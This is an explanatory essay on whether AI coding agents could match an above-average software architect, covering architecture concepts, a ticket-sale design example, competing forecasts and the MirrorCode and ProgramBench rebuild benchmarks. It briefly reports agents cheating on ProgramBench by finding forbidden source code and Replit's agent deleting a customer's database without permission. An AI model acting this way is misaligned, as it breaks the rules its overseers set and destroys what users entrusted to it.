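# Whether AI systems could match an above-average software architect, and what would follow

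## What a software architect does and what "above average" could mean

A software architect decides how to divide a software system into parts, how those parts communicate, and which qualities to give up to gain others. On a small project, one of the programmers does this alongside their other work. Larger organisations make it a job title, and their architects spend much of their time with customers, managers and other teams as well as with code. AI systems already write working programs. Whether they could also do an architect's work better than a typical good professional depends on what that work consists of and how it is measured.

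### Decisions that are hard to change

*SEI Software Architecture Principles and Practices Overview Training* (Kotov and Klein, 2021), a course from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the abstract textbook definition of architecture as "the set of structures needed to reason about the system", meaning its elements, the relations among them and the properties of both. By this definition, every system has an architecture, even if nobody planned it.

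That leaves open which decisions deserve an architect's attention. In *Software Architecture Guide*, Martin Fowler recounts an email exchange with the computer scientist Ralph Johnson, who disliked defining architecture as the decisions a team has to make early. Johnson thought it was closer to the decisions you wish you could get right early. Fowler's 2003 column, excerpted in Brodwall's *Fowler on Architecture* (2003), says people wish this because they see those decisions as hard to change. Lecture slides from UT Dallas give examples, such as whether the system runs on one processor or several, whether its parts wait for each other's replies, and whether it encrypts the information they exchange. A programmer can move a button in an afternoon, but reversing one of these choices can mean changing most of the program.

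Software architecture, then, is the set of decisions about a system's structure that are costly to change later, together with the reasons for them.

Structure matters because people want more from software than correct output. Kotov and Klein tell their students that if the right answer were the only criterion, one unstructured program would do. Everything else customers care about is a quality attribute, meaning a property of a system other than what it computes, such as speed, security, availability (how much of the time it works) or ease of change. These properties conflict. The same course teaches that high performance requires parts that exchange few, small messages, while security requires managing and protecting those messages, which takes time. Giving up some of one quality to get more of another is a trade-off, and Kotov and Klein hold that all design involves trade-offs.

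They also warn that naming a quality attribute does little to specify what a system needs. Every system is easy to change in some respects and hard to change in others, so a demand for a "modifiable" system is meaningless. Architects instead write scenarios that specify an event, the circumstances and a measurable response. For example, a remote user requests a report during a peak period and receives it within five seconds.

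An architecture decision record is a short document that sets out one decision and why the team made it. Michael Nygard proposed the usual format in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He worried that newcomers who met a baffling decision with no explanation could only blindly accept or reverse it. The record gives the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. Fowler (2026), in *Architecture Decision Record*, recommends adding the serious alternatives, how confident the team is, and any change in circumstances that should make the team reconsider.

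Technical debt is commonly defined as design or code that is convenient in the short term but makes a later change more costly or impossible, a definition that *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems* (2021) traces to a seminar at Dagstuhl. Wiese (2026) explains the financial metaphor in *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management*: interest is the extra work the debt causes while it remains, and repayment is the work of removing it. She adds that debt does no harm in a system nobody will change again. Because technical debt concerns future changes, it is hard to see on the day a system launches.

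### A ticket sale, worked through

Suppose a company wants a service to sell a stadium's 50,000 seats. The service must keep working through the first minutes of a popular sale and must never sell a seat twice.

Real ticket sales show the size of the problem. Black Enterprise's *Over 1.6 Million JAŸ-Z Fans Waited In Online Queue For Tickets* (2026) reports that more than 800,000 people queued for each of two nights at Yankee Stadium. During the November 2022 sale for Taylor Swift's tour, Ticketmaster counted 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak. The company had sent entry codes to about 1.5 million people, and in past sales around 40% of those invited had bought, at an average of three tickets each. At that rate it could expect to sell 1.8 million tickets, so it received nearly 2,000 requests for each one. Selling is therefore a small part of the load, and most of the work is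 answering people who will not get tickets.

The architect begins by turning the requirements into scenarios and ranking them. Kotov and Klein teach a device for this, the utility tree, in which the customer rates each scenario's importance and the architect rates its technical risk. The five to seven scenarios at the top then drive the first design. For the ticket service the list might look like this:

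| Scenario | Quality attribute | Importance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 people arrive within a minute; shoppers inside the sale get a reply within two seconds | Performance | High | High |
| Two buyers choose the same seat at the same instant; exactly one gets it | Data integrity | High | Medium |
| A server fails mid-sale; nobody loses a held seat or a place in line | Availability | High | Medium |
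| The company adds a new sales rule within two working weeks | Ease of change | Medium | Medium |
| The seat map shows a sold seat as free for no more than five seconds | Freshness of data | Low | Low |

Two designs are worth comparing. The capacities that follow are assumptions, of the rough kind an architect makes at a whiteboard.

In the first design, the "open door", every visitor goes straight to the sale. A single database holds the seats and can handle 20,000 requests a second. To reserve a seat, the program sends one indivisible instruction to mark it as held for this buyer if it is free. The database carries out the instructions for each seat one at a time, so the second buyer is refused and no seat sells twice. But if 800,000 people each click once every five seconds, the service receives 160,000 requests a second. Suppose half of these only look at the seat map. The architect can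 send those to copies of the database, although the map will then run a few seconds late. The other half try to hold a seat, and they have to go to the original database because a copy might not yet show that the seat has gone. The original database then receives 80,000 requests a second, four times its capacity.

The second design puts a waiting room in front of the same database. A separate, very simple service gives each arrival a numbered place and admits people in order, 10,000 at a time. Those 10,000 shoppers, clicking at the same rate, make 2,000 requests a second, a tenth of what the database can handle. The other 790,000 browsers check every 30 seconds whether their turn has come. That makes about 26,000 checks a second, but each one only compares a place in line with the last place admitted, and cheap web servers can give out copies of that one number without querying the database.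 If a shopper takes four minutes and 40% of shoppers buy three tickets each, the stadium sells out in about 17 minutes, at 3,000 tickets a minute.

The architect chooses the waiting room because it performs better in the top-ranked scenario, but it has two drawbacks. The first is that the sale takes longer than the technology requires. Real companies accept this under pressure: Michigan Public (2022) reported that Ticketmaster slowed some sales and pushed back others in 2022 to stabilise its systems. The second is that the waiting room adds a part that can fail. In American Songwriter's *Ella Langley Fans Express Frustration After Ticketmaster Crashes During The Dandelion Tour*, a fan complains of going from about 3,000th in line to 124,267th when the site crashed during a presale. For an ordinary concert with a few hundred buyers, the open door would have been simpler and adequate.

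A year later, the promoters are angry about bots, programs that grab places in line faster than people can. *Sam Fender Pre-Sale Delayed After 'Sophisticated Bot Attack'* (Lind, 2026) reports a real case in which the singer postponed a stadium presale while the ticket site fought off bots. Garth Brooks took down a sale for the same reason that week. The promoters ask for a limit of one place in line per verified fan, which sounds like a small change.

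But the waiting room gives a place to any browser that connects. It is fast because it doesn't consult any other part of the system. Checking each arrival against the customer accounts would take about 13,000 lookups a second in the first minute, and the accounts service, built for everyday logins, can handle perhaps 1,000. It would be better to verify people in the days before the sale and send each a signed pass, which the waiting room can check by itself with a little arithmetic. That requires a registration page, a way to issue passes, a procedure for lost ones and a new sales calendar. Wiese describes the same pattern in general terms. A developer finds that a two-day change needs a redesign and will take two weeks, the delivery slips, and the customer starts to think about other suppliers.

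The passes would not settle the matter either. Ticketmaster used codes in 2022, and people without codes flooded the site anyway. The company estimated that about 15% of interactions had problems, including code-checking errors that made fans lose tickets already in their carts, according to WOKV's *Ticketmaster cancels public sale of Taylor Swift tour tickets*.

Wiese reproduces a chart of Fowler's that separates debt a team takes on knowingly from debt it discovers later, and careless decisions from prudent ones. A charitable reader could call the anonymous waiting room prudent debt discovered late, for which the motto is "Now we know how we should have done it". A less charitable reading is that bots had been wrecking ticket sales since at least 2022, and an architect who knew the trade would have written in the decision record that admission was anonymous and that the team should reconsider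 if promoters ever wanted one place per fan.

### Designing and coding

The example involves two kinds of work. One is coding, which here means writing the instruction that holds a seat, the counter that admits people and the page that shows the map. Most coding consists of tasks whose results a test can verify quickly and with little effort. The other kind is deciding that the map may run late, that the line needs no names and that a 17-minute sale is acceptable. Both designs pass the obvious test, in which two buyers choose the same seat and only one gets it. Kotov and Klein make the general point that many architectures can deliver a given function, but only a well-chosen one delivers the quality attributes.

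Teaching slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2005) distinguish qualities you can observe while the system runs, such as performance, security and availability, from those you can observe only while a team works on it, such as maintainability. This distinction matters for any attempt at measurement. A rehearsal with 800,000 simulated visitors would have exposed the open door before launch, but the problems with the anonymous line appeared only when people tried to change it.

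Architecture and programming involve different kinds of decision, but the same person can make both. Fowler describes good architecture as "deeply intertwined with programming" and distrusts the word "architecture" because it suggests that the two are separate. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) lists what a programmer has to decide before writing any code: the language, how to organise the code, the data structures, and how to handle errors. An AI system that builds a program from scratch has to make the same decisions, even if nobody asked it for a design.

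An AI system that does software work is usually a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is called its scaffold, and the same model can perform better or worse with a different scaffold. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. One benchmark, ProgramBench, gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, but not the source code. The agent must rebuild the program, and hidden tests check whether its version behaves the same way.

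A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may take more or less time. The horizon applies only to tasks like the ones in the test.

### What marks a good architect

Practitioners tend to describe design expertise as a kind of noticing. According to Fowler, a developer becomes an architect by learning to recognise which elements of a system will cause serious problems if nobody controls them. In the ticket example, both the novice and the expert see that the database is too slow, but only the expert sees that the line has no names in it.

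The most admired designs also accommodate uses nobody had in mind. In *Build to Last*, Howard (2025) interviews Chris Lattner, who began LLVM in 2000. LLVM is a shared foundation for compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can execute. Lattner did not design it for Rust or Swift, but both languages now use it. He credits this to the architecture and to an engineering culture that cared about technical excellence.

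Part of the skill is social. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. What Happens When There Are No “Best Practices”?*, from a textbook for architects, places the job's technical decisions in an "interpersonal and political environment". In a 2003 column, Fowler wrote that the best name he had heard for the role was a colleague's suggestion, "guide", in the sense of a mountaineering guide who teaches the others to fend for themselves and stays on hand for the tricky parts.

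All of this is testimony from experienced people, much of it about famous successes, and it is weaker evidence than an experiment that gives experts and novices the same problem. It also doesn't show how much better a good architect is than a middling one. Architects have no equivalent of chess ratings, and the profession has trouble even defining who counts as an architect. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, the opening of another textbook, says that the industry lacks a good definition of software architecture and that the job has no clear career path of the kind that nurse practitioners and finance managers have. Any claim that an AI system beats the average architect therefore depends on which architects someone chose to compare it with.

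### Three readings of "above average"

Architect-level design work is at least as good as what an above-average professional software architect would produce from the same brief and information. There are three ways to check whether work meets this standard.

The easiest method is an examination that puts design questions to the AI system and a sample of architects to see who gives better answers. This is quick and repeatable, but whoever writes the question has already done some of the architect's work by deciding what to include. A question about the ticket service would mention the rush and the double sale, but it might well leave out bots. Scoring is also awkward because a good design can look nothing like the model answer. Adnan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) concede in *ArchBench*, a benchmark for architecture tasks, that automated measures of textual similarity may not fully capture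 architectural quality.

Blind comparison comes closer to the definition. An architect and an AI system each produce a complete design from the same brief, and experienced judges say which they prefer without knowing who produced which. Judges can weigh trade-offs that no answer key covers. But they are judging a document, and fluent, thorough writing has an advantage regardless of how good the system it describes would be. This favors language models, which are very good at producing such writing.

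The remaining test is to build the systems and see which stays cheaper to run and change. Employers pay for this result, and the other two tests matter only so far as they predict it. This test is also slow and noisy, because the outcome depends on the team, the budget and which changes turn out to be needed. However, Fowler reports that experienced developers expect attention to internal quality to bring benefits within weeks, although he grants that nobody can measure this objectively. If they are right, a trial of a few months with a series of surprise requirements would reveal much of the difference.

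An AI system could easily pass one of these tests and fail another. It might answer every question about waiting rooms correctly and still build an anonymous one. It might win over a panel with an elegant design of fifteen services that a company with four engineers cannot keep running. A plain design, with one database and a counter in front, might lose the blind comparison but cost half as much over three years. Most disagreements about whether AI has reached architect level will arise because people have different results in mind.

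By any of these tests, above average is a much lower bar than best in the field. If it means better than the median architect, about half of working architects already clear it. The ticket service doesn't need an architect of Lattner's standing. Using waiting rooms and checking people before the sale are known remedies, and an architect who reliably chose known remedies and wrote down the reasons would serve most companies well. An AI system could reach that level by avoiding ordinary mistakes, without producing an original design. The O'Reilly textbook on hard problems says that architects constantly face difficulties no one has faced before. If that were true of the average working week, the gap between a good architect and a great one would be smaller than it looks, but the claim seems to describe the top of the profession better than the middle.

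## Three views of whether AI will reach the architect level

People who use the same coding agents disagree about how close those agents are to matching an above-average software architect. Some think AI systems will reach that level within a year or two. Others expect agents to write almost all the code well before anyone should trust them with the design. Many people who practise or teach architecture think the question is badly framed, because they don't see a large part of the job as a skill that a model could be better or worse at.

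### The level is close

The boldest statements come from the companies that build the agents. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the World Economic Forum that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering, according to eWeek's *Anthropic, OpenAI Engineers Say AI Now Writes 100% of Their Code*. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote the same month that he had not made even a small edit by hand for over two months. Fortune (2026) quotes him as counting 49 sets of changes over two days, all written by Claude. An OpenAI engineer who posts as Roon had also stopped writing code. By late February Cherny was saying that the job title "software engineer" could disappear before the end of the year, according to Munis (2026) in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*.

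Most of this concerns coding. Someone decided what those 49 sets of changes should do, and Cherny's tally doesn't show how much of the deciding he did himself. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, offers an argument that reaches further. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to date the arrival of what they called a superhuman coder. This is a system that lets an AI company run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, on 5% of its computing budget. With a last step that takes it from coding to design, the case goes like this:

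1. The length of task that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially for years, and lately the growth has been faster.
2. Agents increasingly notice and repair their own errors. An agent that did this reliably could keep working on a task of any length, so each doubling should come more easily than the one before.
3. Real engineering is harder than the test tasks in a few known ways, such as larger codebases and vaguer instructions. More progress of the same sort will deal with these.
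4. Design is one more skill that training reaches. A system good enough to do all the coding will have picked up at least ordinary professional judgement on the way.

The numbers behind the first premise come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Lifland and Jurkovic took two doubling times from its work, about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and about 3.5 months from 2024 onward. The second is based on few data points. Their central estimate is 4.5 months.

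On the second premise, Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially. They modelled this by making each doubling take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about four, then 3.6, and all the doublings together take 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. Their reasoning rested partly on an analogy with people, for whom going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, though they conceded that this might not carry over to AI.

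For the third premise, they listed the gaps between saturating a benchmark and doing the real job, and guessed how long each would take to close. Three of these gaps are relevant to architecture. The figures are medians, in months at the 2024 pace of AI progress, and the last column combines the estimates of two forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Gap | What the system must do to close it | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
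|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex codebases | Change over 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No supplied feedback | The same, with no tests and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | The same, across several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |

The middle row is the most relevant, because a vague description with no tests is roughly what the ticket promoters would give an architect. Lifland's estimate of six months has an 80% range from under one month to almost four years. The forecasters based their estimates on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and on how far agents' scores fell when the agents could no longer make several attempts and keep the best-scoring one. That drop is a reasonable measure of how much an agent depends on having a score, but a poor measure of whether it can work out what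 a customer needs. Lifland and Jurkovic say they estimated gaps of this kind much less rigorously than the growth in task length, and the AI Futures Project replaced the whole model in December 2025. The model is still interesting because two careful forecasters treated large codebases and vague briefs as delays of months.

The fourth premise has the least support. Lifland and Jurkovic's definition covers implementing experiments but not coming up with ideas or setting priorities. They estimated, however, that the first superhuman coder would have at least the "research taste" of a median researcher at a leading AI company. If coding ability brings median research taste with it, perhaps it also brings median taste in software design. This is an argument by analogy, and the people who find it obvious mostly work at companies that have had great success with AI coding.

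### Coding first, judgement later

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepts nearly all of this for coding. He sets out his position in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). He guessed that on 1 March 2026 the public models, in a good scaffold, had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected about four times.

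Yet in the same essay he describes the models' judgement as "quite bad" in many domains, and he thinks it is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. His explanation has these steps:

1. When a task is easy and cheap to check, developers can train a model on it by rewarding success. An agent at work can also write its own tests and keep improving its program against them.
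2. This loop makes up for poor judgement. Bad decisions show up as failed tests, and the agent can try again.
3. On tasks without such checks, agents make poor choices and have trouble recognising them.
4. Good instincts in one field don't carry over well to others. Outside the fields where developers train a model heavily, its instincts improve mostly through pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns from a huge body of text, and pretraining advances perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI overall.
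5. Agents will therefore take over implementation first, and good judgement will arrive later.

Greenblatt doesn't discuss architects, so applying his views to them is an inference, though a small one. He uses "taste and judgement" to mean making good decisions in cases that aren't totally straightforward. He says AI systems' lack of it is often his main obstacle on loosely specified software tasks, and that it also limits code quality on tightly specified ones. He thinks a core question is how much a job requires understanding the whole and finding a good way to structure it, and how much an agent can do by repeatedly improving the smaller parts. The ticket service is a distributed system, in which many machines share the work, and he thinks such systems are substantially harder to build through small improvements.

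His evidence is mostly his own experience. He set agents to work on two projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, with low code quality. They prioritized poorly and tended to stop too early. He had to remind them to tidy their code, although this was already in their instructions. He withheld the details of both projects, which makes the result hard for others to check. He also thinks later changes to his method would have made most of the code acceptable, so the low quality may be partly due to the scaffold.

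Greenblatt's argument is weakest on how long judgement would lag behind. He thinks that matching the best human experts' research taste is at least several years away at the current pace, but an above-average architect is a much lower standard. He also expected unusually fast progress in pretraining during 2026, which could shrink the problem quickly, and he put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Someone could accept all of his argument and still expect competent AI architects quite soon, though later than competent AI programmers.

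### Architecture is not one level on a ladder

Suppose the woman who ran the stadium's last big sale remembers exactly what the bots did, and never wrote it down. An architect who has lunch with her will hear about it. A coding agent that receives the written brief will build the anonymous waiting room. Several experienced people think that most of architecture is like this, and their case can be put in five premises:

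1. Much of what an architect needs to know is in neither the code nor the documents. People know which service breaks easily, which team has too much to do and what the company means to sell next year.
2. Architects have to hunt requirements down. A customer who could list every constraint for an AI system would already have done a good part of the architect's job.
3. Designs come out of negotiation among people who want different things, and those people have to trust whoever proposes the compromise.
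4. Systems live for years. Good judgement about them comes from watching earlier decisions succeed and fail.
5. Somebody must answer for the result, and a machine cannot.

If these are right, a more capable model makes a better assistant without getting much nearer to being an architect.

Federico Tomassetti, a software engineer, challenges the second premise most strongly. In *Do Software Architects Still Matter in the Age of GenAI?*, an undated essay, he argues that even a far more capable AI would need someone to state the constraints. Without them, it could at best produce a service that sort of works for the typical organisation. He adds that models learn mostly from public code, which includes little of the regulated financial software or thirty-year-old telecoms systems that many architects look after. Jasmin Jahić, who directs computer science studies at Queens' College, Cambridge,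 similarly argues in the University of Cambridge's *How is GenAI changing the role of software architects?* (2026) that the data a task requires is usually inside the organisation, where the model hasn't seen it. According to another University of Cambridge article, missing this context can lead to a system that is unfit for its purpose or far more elaborate and expensive than the customer needed.

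The social premise comes mainly from the software architect Michael Stal. In *The Architecture Paradox* (June 2026), he writes that architects spend considerable time building consensus, explaining trade-offs to people outside engineering and ordering work to minimize disruption to other teams. A language model can't sit in a design review and sense what people are leaving out. In Communications of the ACM's *The End of the Coder?*, James Ivers, who leads a group on AI and architecture at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), says that coders work within limits that other people define, while software engineers work in ambiguous situations and set those limits by talking to the people concerned. He expects AI to displace coders much more than engineers.

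Chris Lattner, whom Howard interviewed in October 2025, defends the premise about time. He thinks a team has to understand its own architecture to keep improving a product, and that people who hand a problem to an agent and hope for the best lose that understanding. He also rejects the extrapolation that Lifland and Jurkovic rely on. He says progress comes as a series of S-curves, each of which looks exponential until it flattens. In 2017 he led Tesla's Autopilot software team and was convinced that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020. His warning is fair, but he gave it before the release of the models that made Greenblatt change his mind.

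Some research also supports this view. *LLMs as Assistants in Software Architecture Design* (2026) compared the design decisions of language models and human architects on several problems. It found that the models suggested relevant options, but the architects often disagreed with or distrusted the suggestions because the models lacked context and were inconsistent. Disagreement is weak evidence of error, since architects also disagree with one another. Staron, in *GenAI*, summarises another paper with a similar division of labour. That paper found AI well suited to brainstorming and drafting requirements, but unable to reliably prioritise requirements or resolve conflicting design decisions.

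The five premises don't all support the same conclusion. Stal's complaints about memory and experience are about current systems, and he lists what would fix the problems, including lasting memory, access to incident reports and team conversations, and the ability to learn from how decisions turn out. Someone could build those things. Part of the gap might close even without new models, because an agent can read a team's architecture decision records.

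Tomassetti's objection about responsibility differs because it applies to an AI system of any ability. He adapts an old saying that a machine cannot be a manager because nobody can hold it accountable. This is an argument about who may have the job, and it doesn't show that a machine's designs would be worse. A company could let an AI system do the designing and have a person sign off on it. That signature would matter if something went wrong. Windows Central's *Engineers don’t write code anymore* describes a 2025 incident in which the coding agent of the software company Replit deleted a customer's database without permission, and a person had to answer for it.

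The definition of architect level assumes equal information, so the test was unfair to an agent that never heard about the bots. Stal and Tomassetti could reply that the test was whether the agent would find out about them.

### What they all accept

Nobody quoted here denies that AI systems write useful code. Tomassetti would let them do much of the work on a routine project such as another restaurant website, and Stal says they can produce a working login service in seconds. Jahić found in his research that adding small AI-written pieces to a project does no significant harm to its quality if the problem is well defined, and that it often helps. Lattner put his own gain from AI at 10 to 20%, which is very different from Cherny's experience, though they were describing different months and different tools.

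They also agree that the code has faults. eWeek reports that engineers at the AI companies admit agents leave dead code behind and overcomplicate simple logic. Ivers treats this as normal. Software engineering developed as a set of practices for catching human mistakes early, and he says AI replaces "one imperfect actor with another".

More surprisingly, they put the boundary between coding and deciding in about the same place. Lifland and Jurkovic leave ideas and priorities out of their definition of a superhuman coder. Greenblatt separates implementation from taste, and Ivers says that coding is often the easy part. Similarly, according to an essay from O'Reilly, models do extremely well at "how" questions, because people have already published the answers, and reach their limit where an architect would say "it depends". The disagreement is over whether AI systems will cross this boundary,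 and how soon.

Everyone also finds that, for now, expert help improves AI's results. Greenblatt expected that 15 minutes of tips each day would help an agent a lot, since it often made mistakes that were obvious to someone who barely knew the project. Jahić says experienced architects gain the most from AI because they can quickly tell which of its suggestions will hold up over time.

Commercial interest doesn't distinguish the camps either. Tomassetti complains that much of the talk about replacing architects is marketing, and Amodei and Cherny do sell a coding agent. But Tomassetti's page advertises software engineering services, Jahić's interview ends with a link to his architecture course, and Howard's begins with a link to a course on software craftsmanship.

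### Where they part

By early 2025, published research on AI and architecture had done little to show which of these positions was right. *Generative AI for Software Architecture* (2025), a review of academic and practitioner writing, found that studies typically did not rigorously test the models' output, and that the field had no sound framework for evaluating it. Opinions have since changed faster than the evidence has, and they differ on four points.

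Claude wrote a C compiler almost entirely on its own, but building a large program may not show that an agent can design one. A program of that size must have some structure, and if agents choose such structures well, Amodei's forecast becomes much easier to believe. Greenblatt's account allows for a more mundane explanation, in which good tests let an agent persist until the program works despite a bad structure. He also finds agents especially good at writing replacements for existing software, where someone else has already decided what the program should do.

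People also disagree about whether AI-written designs last. In announcing a webcast on the subject, SEI (2026) warned that AI tends somewhat to speed up the build-up of technical debt, and that methods that work on small codebases don't always work as well on large ones. Lattner describes a senior engineer who let an agent fix a bug. The fix removed the symptom but put a lot of code in the wrong place, and accepting it would have made the product much worse. Cherny deals with faulty code by having Claude review every set of changes at Anthropic, and he says it catches and fixes many problems. To protect the architecture, such a reviewer would also need to notice code that works but is in the wrong place.

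The views also differ on how fast developers could train judgement, if they can train it at all. Lifland and Jurkovic expected a moderate amount of it to arrive along with coding ability. Greenblatt expects it to lag behind because it is hard to check. Stal thinks it comes from living with the consequences of one's decisions. In architecture those can take years to appear, so the training signal would be very slow. A developer might speed this up by training agents on short trials with surprise requirements. If that worked, part of design judgement would become easy to check, and Greenblatt's argument would then imply rapid progress. It is unclear whether such trials would test enough of an architect's judgement.

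The last disagreement is about how much AI progress would speed up. Lifland and Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would speed it up substantially, which assumes that engineering is a major bottleneck in research. Greenblatt is less sure. He writes that most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or a decent amount of judgement, so excellent performance on easily checked tasks alone should speed up research moderately before something else becomes the limit. But his understanding is that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers with unremarkable taste would speed it up a lot. If he is right, AI systems could transform AI research while their designs were still no better than average.

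## What building whole programs shows about design

Much of the evidence that agents can build large programs comes from tasks in which they write new code to reproduce an existing program's behavior. An agent that never sees the original source code must devise its own structure, so success is some evidence of design ability. The strength of that evidence is harder to judge, and two 2026 benchmarks that use such tasks produced nearly opposite results.

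### How a rebuild task works

One of the two is Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which the research organisation developed with METR. The other is ProgramBench, by researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard. Both consist of rebuild tasks, which go like this:

1. The researchers pick a program that people run by typing commands, usually an open-source one, and compile it. The result runs on a computer, but nobody can read it the way a programmer reads source code.
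2. They put the compiled program and its documentation in a sealed environment with no internet connection. The agent can run the program but can't look inside it.
3. The agent experiments. It tries commands and inputs and notes what the program prints, including the error messages.
4. It writes its own version. In ProgramBench it also chooses the programming language, which MirrorCode's researchers assign.
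5. The researchers run the new program on tests the agent hasn't seen and check that it behaves like the original.

One ProgramBench test for zstd, a file compression tool, compresses random data, corrupts a single byte of the result, and checks that the program reports damage. A typical ProgramBench task has 770 tests, and the agent succeeds in rebuilding the program only if its version passes all of them.

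Hiding tests stops an agent from storing a list of right answers, but an agent with internet access can still look up the source code. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access, they told four models not to do this. A panel of nine AI judges concluded that three of the models had cheated on 20 to 36% of tasks, mostly by finding the source code. The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating, so the researchers blocked access instead of trying to enforce the rule.

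### Two benchmarks, opposite results

MirrorCode's showpiece is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At 40 working hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, which makes the model about 6 to 49 times as fast. In calendar time, it is 24 to 204 times as fast, because it also works nights and weekends. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human time, which was estimated rather than measured. Across the whole range of estimates, the model cost at most about $3 for each hour of skilled work it replaced.

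The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The one they failed involved a niche command for changing date annotations.

In another, less economical run, an agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. That is 456 hours, or more than eleven 40-hour weeks. Epoch AI cites the run as an example of its generous budgets, not as a success. It thinks the most complex programs would take a person months, so on tasks of this size the model may not be much faster per hour worked, though it can work around the clock.

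When MirrorCode was released in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of it overall, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses different limits, so its figures are not comparable with these.

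Reports conflict on whether models rebuilt any of the large programs. The Decoder says that every model failed on all of them. But Clark, in issue 466 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, quotes the benchmark's paper as saying that models did rebuild large programs, including pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. Both could be right if the researchers counted those results as successes despite a failed test, as they did with gotree. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run was perfect. For four more, the best run passed over 99% of tests.

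ProgramBench has 200 programs, ranging from small utilities to the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and the software that runs the PHP language. Nine models attempted each one, and none rebuilt a single program. Opus 4.7 again came first, but it passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks. Within a week of the paper's date, Lieret (2026), one of its lead authors, announced that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve a task. It succeeded at two settings for how much the model thinks, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. Later work still found that the strongest models solved less than 1% of the tasks.

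### Why the same model scores 56% and 0%

Opus 4.7 attempted both benchmarks under quite different conditions.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Solved by Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |
| Cost of an Opus 4.7 run | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |
| Time limit | None at first; 7 days on the current leaderboard | 6 hours |
| Tests the agent can use while working | About two-thirds | None |
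| Programming language | Assigned | The agent's choice |

The model spent 66 times as much on gotree as on an average ProgramBench task, but this may not explain the difference in results, because the ProgramBench limits rarely stopped a run. In 98.1% of the 1,800 runs that Yang and colleagues carried out, the agent submitted its work voluntarily. Only 34 runs used up the six hours, and one reached the limit of 1,000 steps. Opus 4.7 made an average of 93 model calls before stopping, and GPT 5.4 made 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost the most, at $27.09 a task, and reached the 95% mark about half as often as Opus 4.7, although it is also a weaker model.

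A bigger allowance doesn't help an agent that treats an unfinished program as finished. On MirrorCode, the agent has a tool that runs its code against the visible tests and returns the results without ending the session. If 300 tests still fail, the results show that the program needs more work. An agent on ProgramBench could get the same information by running the original program and its own version side by side, but it would have to come up with the right commands to try.

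*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5.5 rebuilding gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates and has a large library of functions. At its fourth step the agent obtained the full list of function groups. Six of them did not come up again in the next 25 steps, and the finished program left them out. That omission alone caused 126 tests to fail. A single scoring run that included a few of those tests would have exposed it.

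The visible tests are probably the most important difference, because they make a long and expensive run worthwhile. Each failed test also gives the agent information about the program that it would otherwise have had to discover.

The scaffolds are too similar to explain much. Both benchmarks use a plain one that gives the agent little more than a command line, although MirrorCode's also condenses earlier work so that the agent can continue after filling the model's context window. A better scaffold does help on ProgramBench. Chen and colleagues had one agent explore the program and write a specification, with headings for things like error patterns and edge cases, before a second agent wrote any code. This improved the share of tests passed by 6.9 to 21.3% across four models. Some of the gain may come from extra effort, because the exploring agent could take up to 1,000 steps of its own.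 Still, the agents did better when the scaffold made them follow an old rule of software engineering, which is to find out what a system must do before building it.

Program size only partly explains the models' failures. The median ProgramBench program has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree. Size surely matters for FFmpeg and PHP, but the models also failed to finish the small utilities, where they scored highest. Line counts are also unreliable. Clark's newsletter lists a MirrorCode program that selects and reorders the columns of a table at 87,000 lines, more than it lists for an entire configuration language. The count presumably includes a larger toolkit that the program belongs to.

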